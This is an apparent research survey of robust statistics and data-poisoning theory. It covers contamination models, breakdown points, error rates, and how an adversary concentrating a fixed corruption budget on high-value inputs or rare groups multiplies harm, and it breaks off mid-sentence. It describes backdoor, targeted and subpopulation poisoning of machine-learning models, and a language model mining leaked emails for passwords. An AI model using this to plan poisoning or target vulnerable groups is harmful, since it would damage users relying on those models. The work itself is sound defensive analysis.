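# Threat models in which data corruption concentrates on high-value inputs

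## How robustness to corrupted data is usually measured

Robust statistics studies methods that still give usable answers when some of the data are wrong. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data or the documents it retrieves. Both fields usually describe how corrupted a dataset is with one number, the share of its records that are corrupt.

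Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient records, and 99% of them are correct. The 1,000 false records all belong to patients with one rare disease, which only 2,000 patients have, so half of the records on that disease are false. A model trained on these records could be wrong about every patient with the disease and still be right about 98% of the hospital's patients.

The global corruption rate, ε, is the chance that a record picked at random is false, which here is 1%. The local corruption rate, ε(x), is the chance of corruption for a particular input or group of inputs. It is 50% for patients with the rare disease and zero for everyone else, which averages to 1% over all patients. This report calls an input high-value if an error on it would greatly harm the user or greatly benefit an attacker, so patients with the rare disease are also high-value inputs if mistakes about the disease tend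 to be fatal. Most of the theory and most of the literature on attacks use only ε.

### Models of contamination

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of data corruption in 1964. The data come from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution the analyst wants to learn about and Q can be any distribution. Each record independently comes from P with probability 1−ε and from Q with probability ε. The adversary may know both P and the analyst's method, but must choose Q before any data exist.

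The idea came out of worries about measurement, not about attackers. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits it to John Tukey, who showed in 1960 how badly some conventional procedures react to deviations too small to notice. Huber calls contamination models "very handy formalizations" of that problem.

Huber's adversary can only add bad points, while total-variation contamination also lets the adversary remove good ones. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), the data come from P − εQ₁ + εQ₂, so the adversary removes some probability in one place and adds it back in another. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that this family is strictly larger than Huber's. In the hospital example, every record has the same chance of being replaced under Huber's model, so about 99% of the true records on the rare disease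 would survive. Total-variation contamination also covers the case where someone overwrites 1,000 of those records and only half survive.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines strong contamination, in which a still stronger adversary inspects n clean samples and then replaces up to εn of them with points of its choice. Learning theorists, who study how to learn a rule from labelled examples, have two models of their own, malicious noise and nasty noise, and write η for the corruption rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two.

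| Model | Which points the adversary can corrupt | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | A random share ε | Draw them from any one distribution Q |
| Total-variation contamination | It shifts the distribution before sampling | Add and remove probability, up to ε |
| Strong contamination | Any εn, after seeing the sample | Replace them with anything |
| Malicious noise | Each example independently with chance η | Replace it, label included, with anything |
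| Nasty noise | About ηn of its choice, after seeing the sample | Replace them, labels included, with anything |

An adversary often gains little by seeing the sample. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) treats strong and total-variation contamination as the same adversary with and without access to the data, and proves that such pairs are equivalent. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) argues that approximately the same holds for deciding which of two distributions produced the data. However, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations for tests about a mean, so the equivalence does not extend to the exact amount of data each task needs.

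For this report, an adversary's ability to choose which examples it corrupts matters more than its ability to see them. A nasty adversary can concentrate all its corruption in one place, while a malicious one can corrupt only examples selected at random. The lowest error that a learner with a deterministic decision rule can guarantee is η/(1−η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, where η is the corruption rate. When η is 1%, these bounds are 1.01% and 2%.

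Blanc and colleagues prove that when an algorithm must work for any distribution of inputs, efficient learning under malicious noise implies efficient learning under nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly the loss of accuracy just given. When the distribution is fixed in advance, the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate may differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming one-way functions (functions easy to compute and hard to invert) exist. For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning the same input with both labels, the gap shrinks back to a factor of two.

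Letting an adversary choose which data to corrupt often only doubles the learner's error on the usual measure. But that measure averages error over all inputs, so an error of 2% could mean the learner is wrong about every patient in the hospital's rare-disease group, which makes up 2% of inputs.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 work and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For a sample of n numbers, the finite-sample breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of values an adversary must replace to be able to move the estimate without limit.

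The whole numbers from 1 to 11 have a mean and median of 6. If an adversary replaces the 11 with 1,100, the mean rises to 105, and a larger replacement can raise it as high as the adversary likes. Corrupting one point is enough to do this, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/11, about 9%.

The median of the numbers 1 to 11 is the sixth in order, which is 6. If an adversary replaces the five largest with values in the billions, the median is still 6. Replacing the five smallest instead moves the median to 11, because the numbers 6 to 11 then fill the first six places, and five replacements can't raise it further. A sixth replacement leaves only five original numbers, so the median is then in the billions. The median's breakdown point is therefore 6/11, about 55%.

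*Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives the general formulas as 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for the median. If the adversary adds points instead of replacing them, the figures become 1/(n+1) and 1/2. Davies and Gather show that the median's figure under replacement is the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when every point shifts equally. The measure is still commonly used. For example, *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) proves the same value, (n+1)/(2n) for odd n, for a robust average whose data points are distributions.

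The breakdown point is a blunt measure, though, because it only counts errors that can grow without limit. Five bad values moved the median from 6 to 11, the top of the original data, and this does not count as breakdown. The measure can also be gamed. Davies and Gather build a regression estimator with a breakdown point of 1 by taking ordinary least squares and capping its output at ±n. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using procedures with one below 5%.

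### How large the error is

To say how far off an estimate is, short of disaster, statisticians prove error rates. The textbook case is linear regression, where an analyst predicts an outcome y from p measurements X. In the clean data the measurements are independent standard normal variables, and y equals Xᵀβ plus normal noise, where β is the list of p true coefficients. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, give the best achievable error under Huber contamination as

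‖β̂ − β‖₂ of order σ(√(p/n) + ε).

Here β̂ is the estimate, the double bars denote the length of the difference between estimated and true coefficients, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in y, n is the number of records, and "of order" leaves out a constant factor. The term √(p/n) reflects the error that comes from limited data even without corruption, and ε reflects the error that corruption adds.

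With 100 measurements, 10,000 records and 1% corruption, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.01, and the corruption hardly matters. With a million records, it is 0.01 + 0.01. After that, more data barely helps, because the second term does not depend on n. The rate holds for ε below some constant smaller than 1/2, and at 1/2 or above no method has bounded error.

Why can't more data get rid of the ε? Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for the simpler task of estimating the mean of a normal distribution:

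1. Take two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε. They overlap almost completely.
2. Choose one contaminating distribution for each, so as to fill in exactly what that mixture lacks compared with the other.
3. The two mixtures are now identical. An analyst with infinitely many samples learns the mixture perfectly and still cannot tell which mean was the true one.

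In one dimension, the ordinary median achieves an error of order ε, so the upper and lower bounds match. Weaker assumptions about the clean data raise the lower bound. If the analyst knows only that the distribution's variance is at most σ², the best possible error is of order σ√ε. At 1% corruption, that is a tenth of σ instead of a hundredth (again ignoring constants).

Robust estimation is harder in many dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error of order ε√d in d dimensions. Tukey's median, a point that lies deep in the data from every direction, avoids the factor of √d. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove that its squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger, and that no estimator does better. With 10,000 records in 100 dimensions, Tukey's median can tolerate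 on the order of 1,000 outliers before its error rate gets worse, compared with about 100 for the coordinate-by-coordinate median. Computing Tukey's median exactly is intractable in general, and efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension first appeared in 2016.

Chen and colleagues also connect the two ways of measuring robustness. If an estimator's error stays below δ when a share ε of the data is bad, then at least that share must be bad before the error can exceed δ. A rate therefore contains the information in a breakdown point and much more.

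When the measurements are standard normal, the squared length of β̂ − β in the regression bound equals the average squared error that the wrong coefficients add to predictions for new patients. For a patient with unusual measurements, the added error can be much larger than that average.

### Poisoning attacks and their rate

Security researchers classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, also called an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to reduce the model's overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause errors on one or a few specific inputs without affecting the rest. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to behave a certain way only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The 2023 edition of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency,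 lists these three types separately, along with model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model directly.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) puts these goals in a common form. The attacker adds m poisoned points to the training set to make the model fail on one distribution while keeping its performance unchanged on another. In a backdoor attack, the model should fail on inputs with the trigger added and perform as before on the same inputs without it. This form specifies where the damage is meant to fall, unlike the number that papers usually report, which is the share of the training set that the attacker controls.

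Reporting the corruption rate makes sense for availability attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains that in a typical label-flipping attack, the attacker can change some fraction ε of the labels, and the interesting question is how someone with 1% of the data could cause a 10% rise in test error. The rate also serves as a rough measure of the attack's difficulty and risk. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that flipping a large share of the labels requires a lot of control over the data and may make the victim suspicious. An attack that works at a lower rate is therefore better, so researchers had good reason to advertise low rates. Defences proven to work up to some ε are naturally compared on the same scale.

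By 2022, comparisons of attacks routinely listed the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker corrupts. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, groups attacks by whether they poison up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, or more. The rate varies a lot by type of attack. According to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), backdoor attacks typically alter less than 10% of the data, whereas existing availability attacks assume that the attacker can alter all of it. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) focuses on low rates, where a victim might scrape only a handful of poisoned samples from the web.

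The percentage of training data corrupted is a poor measure for targeted attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* mentions that 50 poisoned points might be enough to cause an error on a single test input. Fifty points are 5% of a training set of a thousand and 0.005% of a training set of a million, and a reader can't tell from either percentage that the attacker was targeting one input.

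### Why a single rate was attractive

ε is still a reasonable choice because it is simple. An analyst who can put an upper limit on the share of bad records can use the theorems without knowing anything about the adversary. Because Q is arbitrary, the same bound holds whether the bad records come from a broken sensor, a careless clerk or a competent attacker.

It also gives clean mathematical results. The two-mixtures argument gives a lower bound on the error, a good estimator gives an upper bound, and in many problems the two match, so there is no point in looking for a better estimator. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) adds that an estimator that is optimal in this model is both efficient on clean data and robust to bad data, so statisticians need not study the two properties separately. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri,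 Li and Courtade, 2025) reports that tight or nearly tight rates are now known for many basic tasks under all the common models of corruption.

Chaudhuri and colleagues note in the same paper that these models share the drawback of assuming one corruption rate for the whole dataset. They find it unreasonable to expect similar error rates in every part of a large biomedical dataset, which pools records from different institutions and years.

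In the hospital example, the regression bound with ε = 1% holds for a model of all 100,000 patients, provided they all follow the same linear rule. An analyst who models only the 2,000 patients with the rare disease has to use ε = 1/2, for which the formula gives no bound.

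## What a fixed budget can do when the adversary chooses where to spend it

The fixed-fraction models allow errors to be concentrated on particular inputs. Under strong contamination and nasty noise, the adversary picks which records to corrupt, so it could pick the ones on the hospital's rare disease, and the theorems would still hold. But the theorems don't account for how much harm a mistake on a given input does. A regression theorem bounds the error in one set of coefficients that all inputs share, and a learning theorem bounds the fraction of inputs on which the learner is wrong.

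Blanc and colleagues recall that, under nasty noise, a learner with unlimited computing time can reduce its error to the order of the corruption rate by searching for the rule that agrees with the most examples. This limits only how often the rule is wrong, so its mistakes could still cover the whole rare-disease group.

A bound on a global parameter gives a stronger guarantee than that. In linear regression, the error in the prediction for a patient with measurements x is xᵀ(β̂ − β), whose absolute value is at most the length of x times the length of β̂ − β. A bound on the error in the coefficients therefore limits the prediction error for every patient, though the limit is loose for patients with unusual measurements. This is possible because the other 98,000 patients follow the same rule as those with the rare disease, so their records carry information about the rare cases. If patients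 with the rare disease follow a different rule, the other records don't provide that information.

When a learner applies one rule to all inputs, corrupting some records can also change its predictions for others. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) describes a learner that must choose between "always 0" and "always 1" when half of all inputs have label 0 and half have label 1. The learner picks the majority label in its sample, which is nearly tied, so flipping a few labels can reverse its choice. This changes the prediction for every input, including those whose records the adversary did not alter, while overall accuracy stays at about 50%.

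The calculations below ignore both kinds of sharing. They assume that corruption on an input causes an error only on that input, as in a system that looks up the record. They are simple derivations from the definitions, not published findings, although each is close to published theorems.

### Uneven stakes

Let v(x) be the stake on input x, meaning the loss if the system gets x wrong. With a local corruption rate ε(x), the expected loss per input is the average of ε(x)v(x). The budget requires ε(x) to average ε. An adversary who spreads its corruption evenly causes a loss of ε times the average stake. The most it can cause follows from a swapping argument:

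1. Suppose the adversary spends some corruption on one input while another, with a higher stake, is not yet fully corrupt. Moving corruption from the first to the second raises the loss and leaves the global rate unchanged.
2. So the best plan is to set ε(x) = 1 on the share ε of inputs with the highest stakes, and zero elsewhere.
3. The largest expected loss is therefore ε times the mean of v over its top ε fraction.

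In finance, this mean over the worst tail is called conditional value at risk. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) restate the identity behind step 3 in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The highest average a quantity can reach over any subpopulation of at least a given size is its mean over the top fraction of that size. They use this identity to check a finished model on subgroups that nobody named in advance. Here the subpopulation is the set of corrupted inputs.

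Suppose a mistake about the rare disease does 100 units of harm and any other mistake does 1. The hospital's system makes 1,000 errors, so it is 99% accurate no matter which patients they affect. If the errors fall at random, about 20 affect patients with the disease and 980 affect others, for a total of 2,980 units of harm. If all 1,000 affect patients with the disease, the total is 100,000 units, about 34 times as much.

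Real stakes may be far more uneven than this. The Pareto law is a standard model for very uneven quantities. Under it, the chance that a stake exceeds some level is proportional to that level raised to the power −α. For α above 1, the top fraction ε of inputs holds a fraction ε^(1−1/α) of the total stakes. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula, but its exponent equals α + 1 in the notation used here.

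According to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), the 80/20 rule holds exactly when α is 1.16. At that value, the top 1% of inputs holds about 53% of the total value. When α is 2, the top 1% holds 10%. In either case, corruption spread evenly over 1% of the inputs would destroy 1% of the total.

Shrinking the budget helps little. When α is 1.16, a tenfold cut in the corruption rate reduces the worst loss by just over a quarter, and corrupting only 0.1% of inputs still lets an adversary affect 38% of the total stakes.

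*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates exponents for a dozen real quantities, which indicate how unevenly each is distributed. The shares below come from applying the formula to five of those estimates.

| Quantity | α | Share held by top 1% | Share held by top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth of the richest Americans | 1.09 | 68% | 57% |
| Telephone calls received in a day | 1.22 | 44% | 29% |
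| Populations of US cities | 1.30 | 35% | 20% |
| Hits on websites in a day | 1.40 | 27% | 14% |
| Copies sold of bestselling books | 2.51 | 6% | 2% |

None of these quantities is the stake on a model's prediction, so the table only shows which values of α are plausible. The fits also hold only above a minimum, which is $600 million for net worth and 40,000 people for cities. Many lopsided quantities don't follow a power law at all, and the same work gives wildfire sizes and sightings per bird species as likely exceptions. An analyst who has stakes for actual inputs can skip the power law and average the top 1% of them.

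### Rare groups

An adversary that wants to do as much harm as possible to one group can use its whole budget there. If the group makes up a share m of the data, its local corruption rate is then ε/m, or 1 if ε is larger than m. A 1% budget corrupts a tenth of a group that makes up 10% of the data, half of a 2% group, and all of a 1% group. When half of a group's records are false and the false ones agree with each other, no method can tell from the group's own records which half is true. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same arithmetic, with d coins that each supply 1/d of the data.

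An adversary who can't choose which records to corrupt can do nearly as much damage. Under Huber's model, about 1,980 of the 2,000 true records on the rare disease remain. But the adversary decides what the 1,000 replacement records contain, and it can make all of them false records about the disease. The hospital then has about 2,980 records on the disease, 34% of them false.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove a theorem with the same dependence on m, the minority's share of the population. Their adversary is the malicious one, who corrupts examples selected at random. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. For any learner there is a problem in which, with probability at least one half, the adversary adds at least ε/(2m) to that gap, up to a maximum of 1, while the learner's overall accuracy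 is still the best possible. With a 1% budget and a 2% minority, the extra gap is at least 25 percentage points, and more data does not reduce it.

They sketch the proof for a companion theorem, in which accuracy suffers as well. It resembles the two-mixtures argument for Huber's model:

1. Take two possible worlds that differ only on two rare kinds of people, who together make up a share of about ε. One kind belongs to the minority and the other to the majority.
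2. In each world the adversary adds mirror-image examples of these people, with group and label swapped. The corrupted data from the two worlds are now identical.
3. The learner must pick a rule without knowing which world it is in. The wrong rule misjudges a share of about ε of the population, so overall accuracy drops by only about ε.
4. Half of those people, a share of ε/2, are in the minority. Within a group of size m that comes to ε/(2m).

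Konstantinov and Lampert also construct learners that match these limits up to constant factors when data are plentiful, so ε/m is the right order of magnitude. But their lower bounds are proved using problems built to be hard. A learner that can give everyone the same decision can always be perfectly fair, though it may not be accurate.

### A different population in use

A guarantee about average error holds for the distribution that the data came from. Let p be that distribution, and let q be the distribution of inputs that people actually bring to the system. If the system is wrong on a set of inputs that has probability ε under p, its error rate under q is at most min(1, ε·sup q/p). The error rate can reach this bound if q/p is at its maximum on a set large enough to contain all the errors.

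Suppose another clinic adopts the hospital's model, and 20% of the clinic's patients have the rare disease instead of 2%. The ratio is 10 for these patients, so a 1% error rate can become 10%. At a specialist centre where every patient has the disease, the ratio is 50 and the error rate can reach 50%. The 2% error that the best learners guarantee under nasty noise could become 100% there. The guarantee does not cover any inputs in the new population that never occur under p. A human judge's error rate also depends on the questions used to measure it.

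Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the distributions whose ratio to p never exceeds 1/a are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share a of p, and that the worst expected loss over them is again the mean of the top fraction a of losses. The change of population is therefore the stakes calculation with q/p in place of v. A rare group is the case in which v is 1/m inside the group and zero outside.

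All three amplifications are therefore the same calculation with different weights, so multiplying them together would count the same concentration more than once. Whatever the weights, concentrating corruption can make the weighted loss at most 1/ε times what spreading it evenly would cause, which is a factor of 100 for a 1% budget.

### When valuable inputs cost more to attack

So far, we have assumed that corrupting any record uses the same amount of the adversary's budget. One objection is that people guard valuable things better. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, quotes a textbook principle that computer items "must be protected to a degree consistent with their value", but finds it too vague for deciding which defences one can skip.

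To account for protection, let c(x) be the cost of corrupting input x and let the budget limit total cost. The swapping argument still works per unit of cost, so the adversary corrupts inputs in decreasing order of v/c until the budget runs out.

Suppose the hospital's adversary has a budget of 1,000 units and falsifying an ordinary record takes 1 unit. Attacking only ordinary records then causes a loss of 1,000. If a record on the rare disease also takes 1 unit, the adversary can cause a loss of 100,000. If it takes 10 units, the adversary can falsify only 100 such records, but the loss of 10,000 is still ten times the loss from attacking ordinary records. At 100 units the two attacks cause equal losses, and at 200 the adversary does more damage by attacking only ordinary records.

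So protection must rise at least as fast as value to remove the incentive to concentrate. Annibale, Coolen and Bianconi (2010), in *Network resilience against intelligent attacks constrained by degree dependent node removal cost*, find the same kind of threshold for attacks on networks. Networks whose links follow a power law have a few very well-connected nodes that are obvious targets. If the cost of disabling a node rises fast enough with its number of links, these networks withstand even optimised attacks better than networks with more evenly distributed links.

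In software, protection apparently doesn't rise in proportion to the number of users. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that the programs with the most users are the best protected and that attackers still prefer them. Breaking a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. This argument concerns criminals who hack software for money, and the cost of corrupting data could scale differently.

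A better argument for the reply is that attackers often don't know which targets are valuable. Herley includes the search for worthwhile victims in an attacker's costs. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Such signs are hard to find, so most worthwhile victims escape. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attacks that take effort for each victim require value to be both visible and highly concentrated.

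High-value inputs are therefore safer than the stakes calculation implies when their value is hidden, because an adversary who can't rank the inputs can't find the top 1%. They lose this protection when the adversary already knows which inputs matter, such as when someone wants a search engine to give a false answer about one particular company.

Language models also weaken the protection that valuable inputs get from being hard to find. Carlini and colleagues used one to search half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its hits were correct. A conventional scanner found about 300, with just under 70% correct. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the scanner, but the researchers expected the models' price to fall. Cheaper search makes the most valuable targets easier to find, but it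 also makes modest ones worth attacking, so some of the extra attacks would hit targets outside the top 1%.

The effort required to corrupt data deters only people who are trying to cause errors. A tired clerk makes mistakes without effort and without targeting particular inputs.

### When the average is enough

An analyst can learn most of what matters from the global corruption rate if stakes are roughly even. When no stake is more than K times the average, the worst loss is at most K times the loss from evenly spread corruption. Similarly, a deliberate attacker gains nothing by singling out high-value inputs if the budget needed to corrupt an input rises at least in proportion to its value.

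A cap on the local rate limits the damage even when stakes are extremely uneven. Under the Pareto law with α at 1.16 and a global rate of 1%, an adversary facing no cap could destroy 53% of the total stakes. If no input can have a local rate above 2%, the adversary must spread its budget over half of all inputs. The top half holds 91% of the stakes, and the adversary destroys 2% of that, or 1.8% of the total. Even a loose cap of 10% would reduce the loss to about 7%.

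Such a cap can come from how people organise the work. Suppose 1% of the hospital's clerks falsify every record they handle. If the hospital assigns records to clerks at random, each record has a 1% chance of being false, whatever the disease. If it gives all the records on the rare disease to one clerk, the local rate for that disease can be 100%.

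## Statistical models in which the corruption rate varies from point to point

Statisticians have proved results under several assumptions about the local corruption rate, mostly for linear regression and binary classification. In regression, the fitted model depends more on some records than on others, so those records matter more even if all errors are equally serious.

### Leverage

A leverage point is a record whose input values lie far from those of the other records. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls a leverage point good if its response follows the majority's pattern and bad if it doesn't. A record with ordinary inputs and an unusual response is a vertical outlier.

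Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between a response and the model's prediction. A single extreme response can move the fit arbitrarily far. The obvious fix is to minimise the sum of absolute residuals instead, which gives median regression. This is robust to vertical outliers but still fails with bad leverage points.

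With one input and a line through the origin, median regression picks the slope b that minimises the sum of |yᵢ − bxᵢ|, which equals the sum of |xᵢ| · |yᵢ/xᵢ − b|. The estimate is therefore a weighted median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, with weights |xᵢ|.

Suppose 999 true records have standard normal inputs, so their weights average 0.8 and add up to about 800. If an adversary adds a record with an absurd response and an input of 1, the estimate barely moves, because the record's weight is only 1. With an input of 1,000, the added record outweighs all the others together and the line passes through it. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) accordingly gives the breakdown point of both median regression and least squares as 0% in large samples.

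Statisticians first tried giving less weight to records with unusual inputs. This makes the fit more stable, but the breakdown point of the standard versions still falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the h smallest squared residuals and ignores the other n − h records. The false record with an input of 1,000 lies far from the line that fits the majority, so the method ignores it. The breakdown point is close to 50% when h is just over half of n, and 25% when h is three quarters of n, the usual choice.

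Zaman, Rousseeuw and Orhan (2001), in *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques*, applied the method to published economic regressions. In a regression explaining growth in 22 rich countries, ordinary residuals showed no outliers, but least trimmed squares flagged Canada, Turkey and New Zealand as bad leverage points. Removing those three raised the p-value for population growth from 0.06 to 0.73. Zaman and colleagues explain that the usual check, which deletes one record at a time, misses such cases because outliers that sit close together mask each other. When one is deleted, the others still pull the fitted line toward them. Corruption concentrated in one region of the inputs is therefore harder to detect than the same amount spread throughout.

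Least trimmed squares fits the majority's pattern, which can harm a minority that follows a different one. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* describes a regression on 56,744 stars in which the method revealed a large group of bad leverage points that least squares had hidden. These points were giant stars, which do behave differently from other stars. The method would treat patients with the hospital's rare disease the same way if they followed a different rule from other patients, even if all their records were true. The same work warns that standard robust methods might ignore a yes-or-no input that is "no" for 90% of records, and the rare-disease input is "no" for 98%.

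### Dropping a few influential records

A record does not have to look strange to have a large influence. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how many records an analyst would have to drop from a published study to change its conclusion. Trying every subset is hopeless: with 400 records and one second per analysis, checking every set of four would take over 33 years. They use an approximation instead:

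1. Give every record a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight changes. This is the record's influence score.
2. Sort the records by score and drop those that hold the estimate up the most, until the scores predict the desired change.
3. Run the original analysis again without them. If the conclusion changes, then dropping that many records is enough, although a smaller set may exist.

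They applied this to seven randomised trials of microcredit and to several other well-known studies. The table gives some of their results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Study and outcome | Original estimate | Dropped to change the sign | Dropped for a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, household profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, household profit | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.7%) | 38 (4.0%) |
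| Medicaid in Oregon, health not poor | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 219 (0.94%) |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, poor households' consumption | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) | 986 (9.4%) |

The Mexican microcredit trial covered 16,561 households, and dropping a single one changes the sign of the estimate. Because the estimate was never distinguishable from zero, this is less worrying than the fact that dropping 15 households turns a noisy negative result into a significant positive one. The Oregon result is even more worrying for anyone who relies on standard errors, since the original estimate was more than five standard errors from zero. But not every result is this fragile, as the main cash-transfer result holds even when several percent of the sample is dropped.

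Outliers alone do not explain why dropping a few data points can change a result. In the cash-transfer study, the economists had already removed extreme consumption values among households too well off to receive the transfers, but dropping three households still makes the estimated effect on that group non-significant in each of the two later periods.

More data does not help either. When the analyst drops a share α of the records, the estimate moves by about α times their mean influence. This is the same calculation as for uneven stakes, with influence in place of harm. If influence scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, dropping the most influential 1% moves the estimate by about 0.027s, whatever the sample size. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96s/√n on either side of the estimate. Beyond about 5,400 records, dropping 1% can move the estimate by more than that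 margin.

Broderick and colleagues were concerned with missing survey responses and slightly different populations, not attackers. But deleting records is milder tampering than rewriting them, so their figures are best read as a lower limit on what an adversary with the same budget could do.

### Clean inputs and a uniform rate

Leverage helps an attacker who can falsify inputs. If the inputs are clean and only responses can be false, it can help the analyst instead. Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose regression bound for Huber contamination was of order σ(√(p/n) + ε), also study this case. Every record's inputs are true, and with probability ε its response comes from an arbitrary distribution, which may depend on the inputs. The local corruption rate is therefore ε everywhere. The best achievable error is of order

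σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)),

where e is about 2.718 and stops the logarithm from falling below 1. Unlike the Huber bound, this one goes to zero as n grows, even if ε stays fixed.

The second term goes to zero very slowly as the number of records grows. With 100 measurements and 1% corruption, it is about 0.0087 for a million records and 0.0038 for a billion, compared with 0.01 under Huber's model at any sample size (ignoring constants). So the result matters more for what it shows about clean inputs than for the improvement in accuracy.

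For a single input, the estimator that achieves this is simple:

1. Among records with similar inputs, a share ε of false responses can shift the median response by an amount of order σε.
2. A slope is a response divided by an input, so a shift of σε at input X changes the estimated slope by σε/|X|. The same corruption does a third as much damage at X = 3 as at X = 1.
3. The analyst therefore keeps only the records with |X| of at least t and runs median regression on them. If n(t) records remain, the error is of order (σ/t)(1/√n(t) + ε).
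4. A higher t weakens the corruption but leaves fewer records. The best balance is near t = √(½ log(nε² + e)), which rises slowly with n.

This method keeps only the extreme points, which robust methods usually treat as suspect. With a million records and 1% corruption, the cutoff is about 1.52, so the analyst keeps roughly 128,000 records. The error due to corruption falls by about a third.

The benefit depends on how many extreme inputs there are. When the inputs follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the second term improves to ε/log(nε²/p + e). Under Huber's model, heavier tails make no difference to the rate.

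The best achievable error also depends on how much the false responses may depend on the inputs. In a weaker model, which describes a faulty instrument better than an adversary, the corruption replaces only the noise term, in the same way at every input. The best error is then of order σ√(p/n)/(1−ε), provided there are enough records, so corrupting half the responses raises the error no more than losing three quarters of the data would.

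### What happens when corruption follows the extreme inputs

The cutoff estimator relies on the extreme records being as clean as the rest. Suppose an adversary with the same 1% budget can choose which records to corrupt. About 2% of standard normal inputs have |X| above 2.33, so the adversary can falsify half of the responses there.

With a million records and a cutoff of 1.52, all 10,000 false responses are among the 128,000 the analyst keeps, so the corruption rate in that set is about 8%. By a first-order calculation, the cutoff now roughly doubles the error compared with median regression on all the data, whereas it reduced the error when corruption was uniform. More data makes this worse, because the recommended cutoff rises with the number of records. At around 500 million records it reaches 2.33. Half of the responses the analyst uses are then false, and the estimate can take any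 value.

A cleverer estimator can't recover the lost ground. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the local rate only has to average ε over the inputs, the best achievable error is again of order σ(√(p/n) + ε). The lower bound comes from an adversary that makes two opposite rules look identical. With one input, it works as follows:

1. Suppose the true slope is either β or −β. At input x, the two rules predict responses that differ by 2βx.
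2. To make the responses at x look the same under both rules, the adversary must falsify a share of them that grows with |βx|/σ. Near zero this costs almost nothing, and far out it costs a lot.
3. The average share over all inputs is of order |β|/σ. A budget of ε is therefore enough whenever |β| is at most some constant times σε, and then no amount of data reveals which slope is true.

If the corruption rate can't exceed ε at any input, the adversary can't corrupt enough data to carry out step 2 at extreme inputs, which are the inputs the cutoff estimator uses.

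The adversary does less damage here than the hospital example might suggest. It removes the logarithmic improvement and the guarantee that more data eventually eliminates the error, but it can't push the best achievable error above the Huber rate, because all inputs share one set of coefficients. The fixed-fraction theory is therefore about right for a shared linear rule, even when the adversary concentrates its corruption.

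Analysts with many measurements lose even less in practice, because they probably could not have had the improvement anyway. In high dimension, the lengths of normal input vectors are all close to √p, so there are no unusually long ones to keep. The optimal estimator has to apply a separate cutoff in every direction, and computing it is intractable. Diakonikolas and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that no efficient substitute exists:

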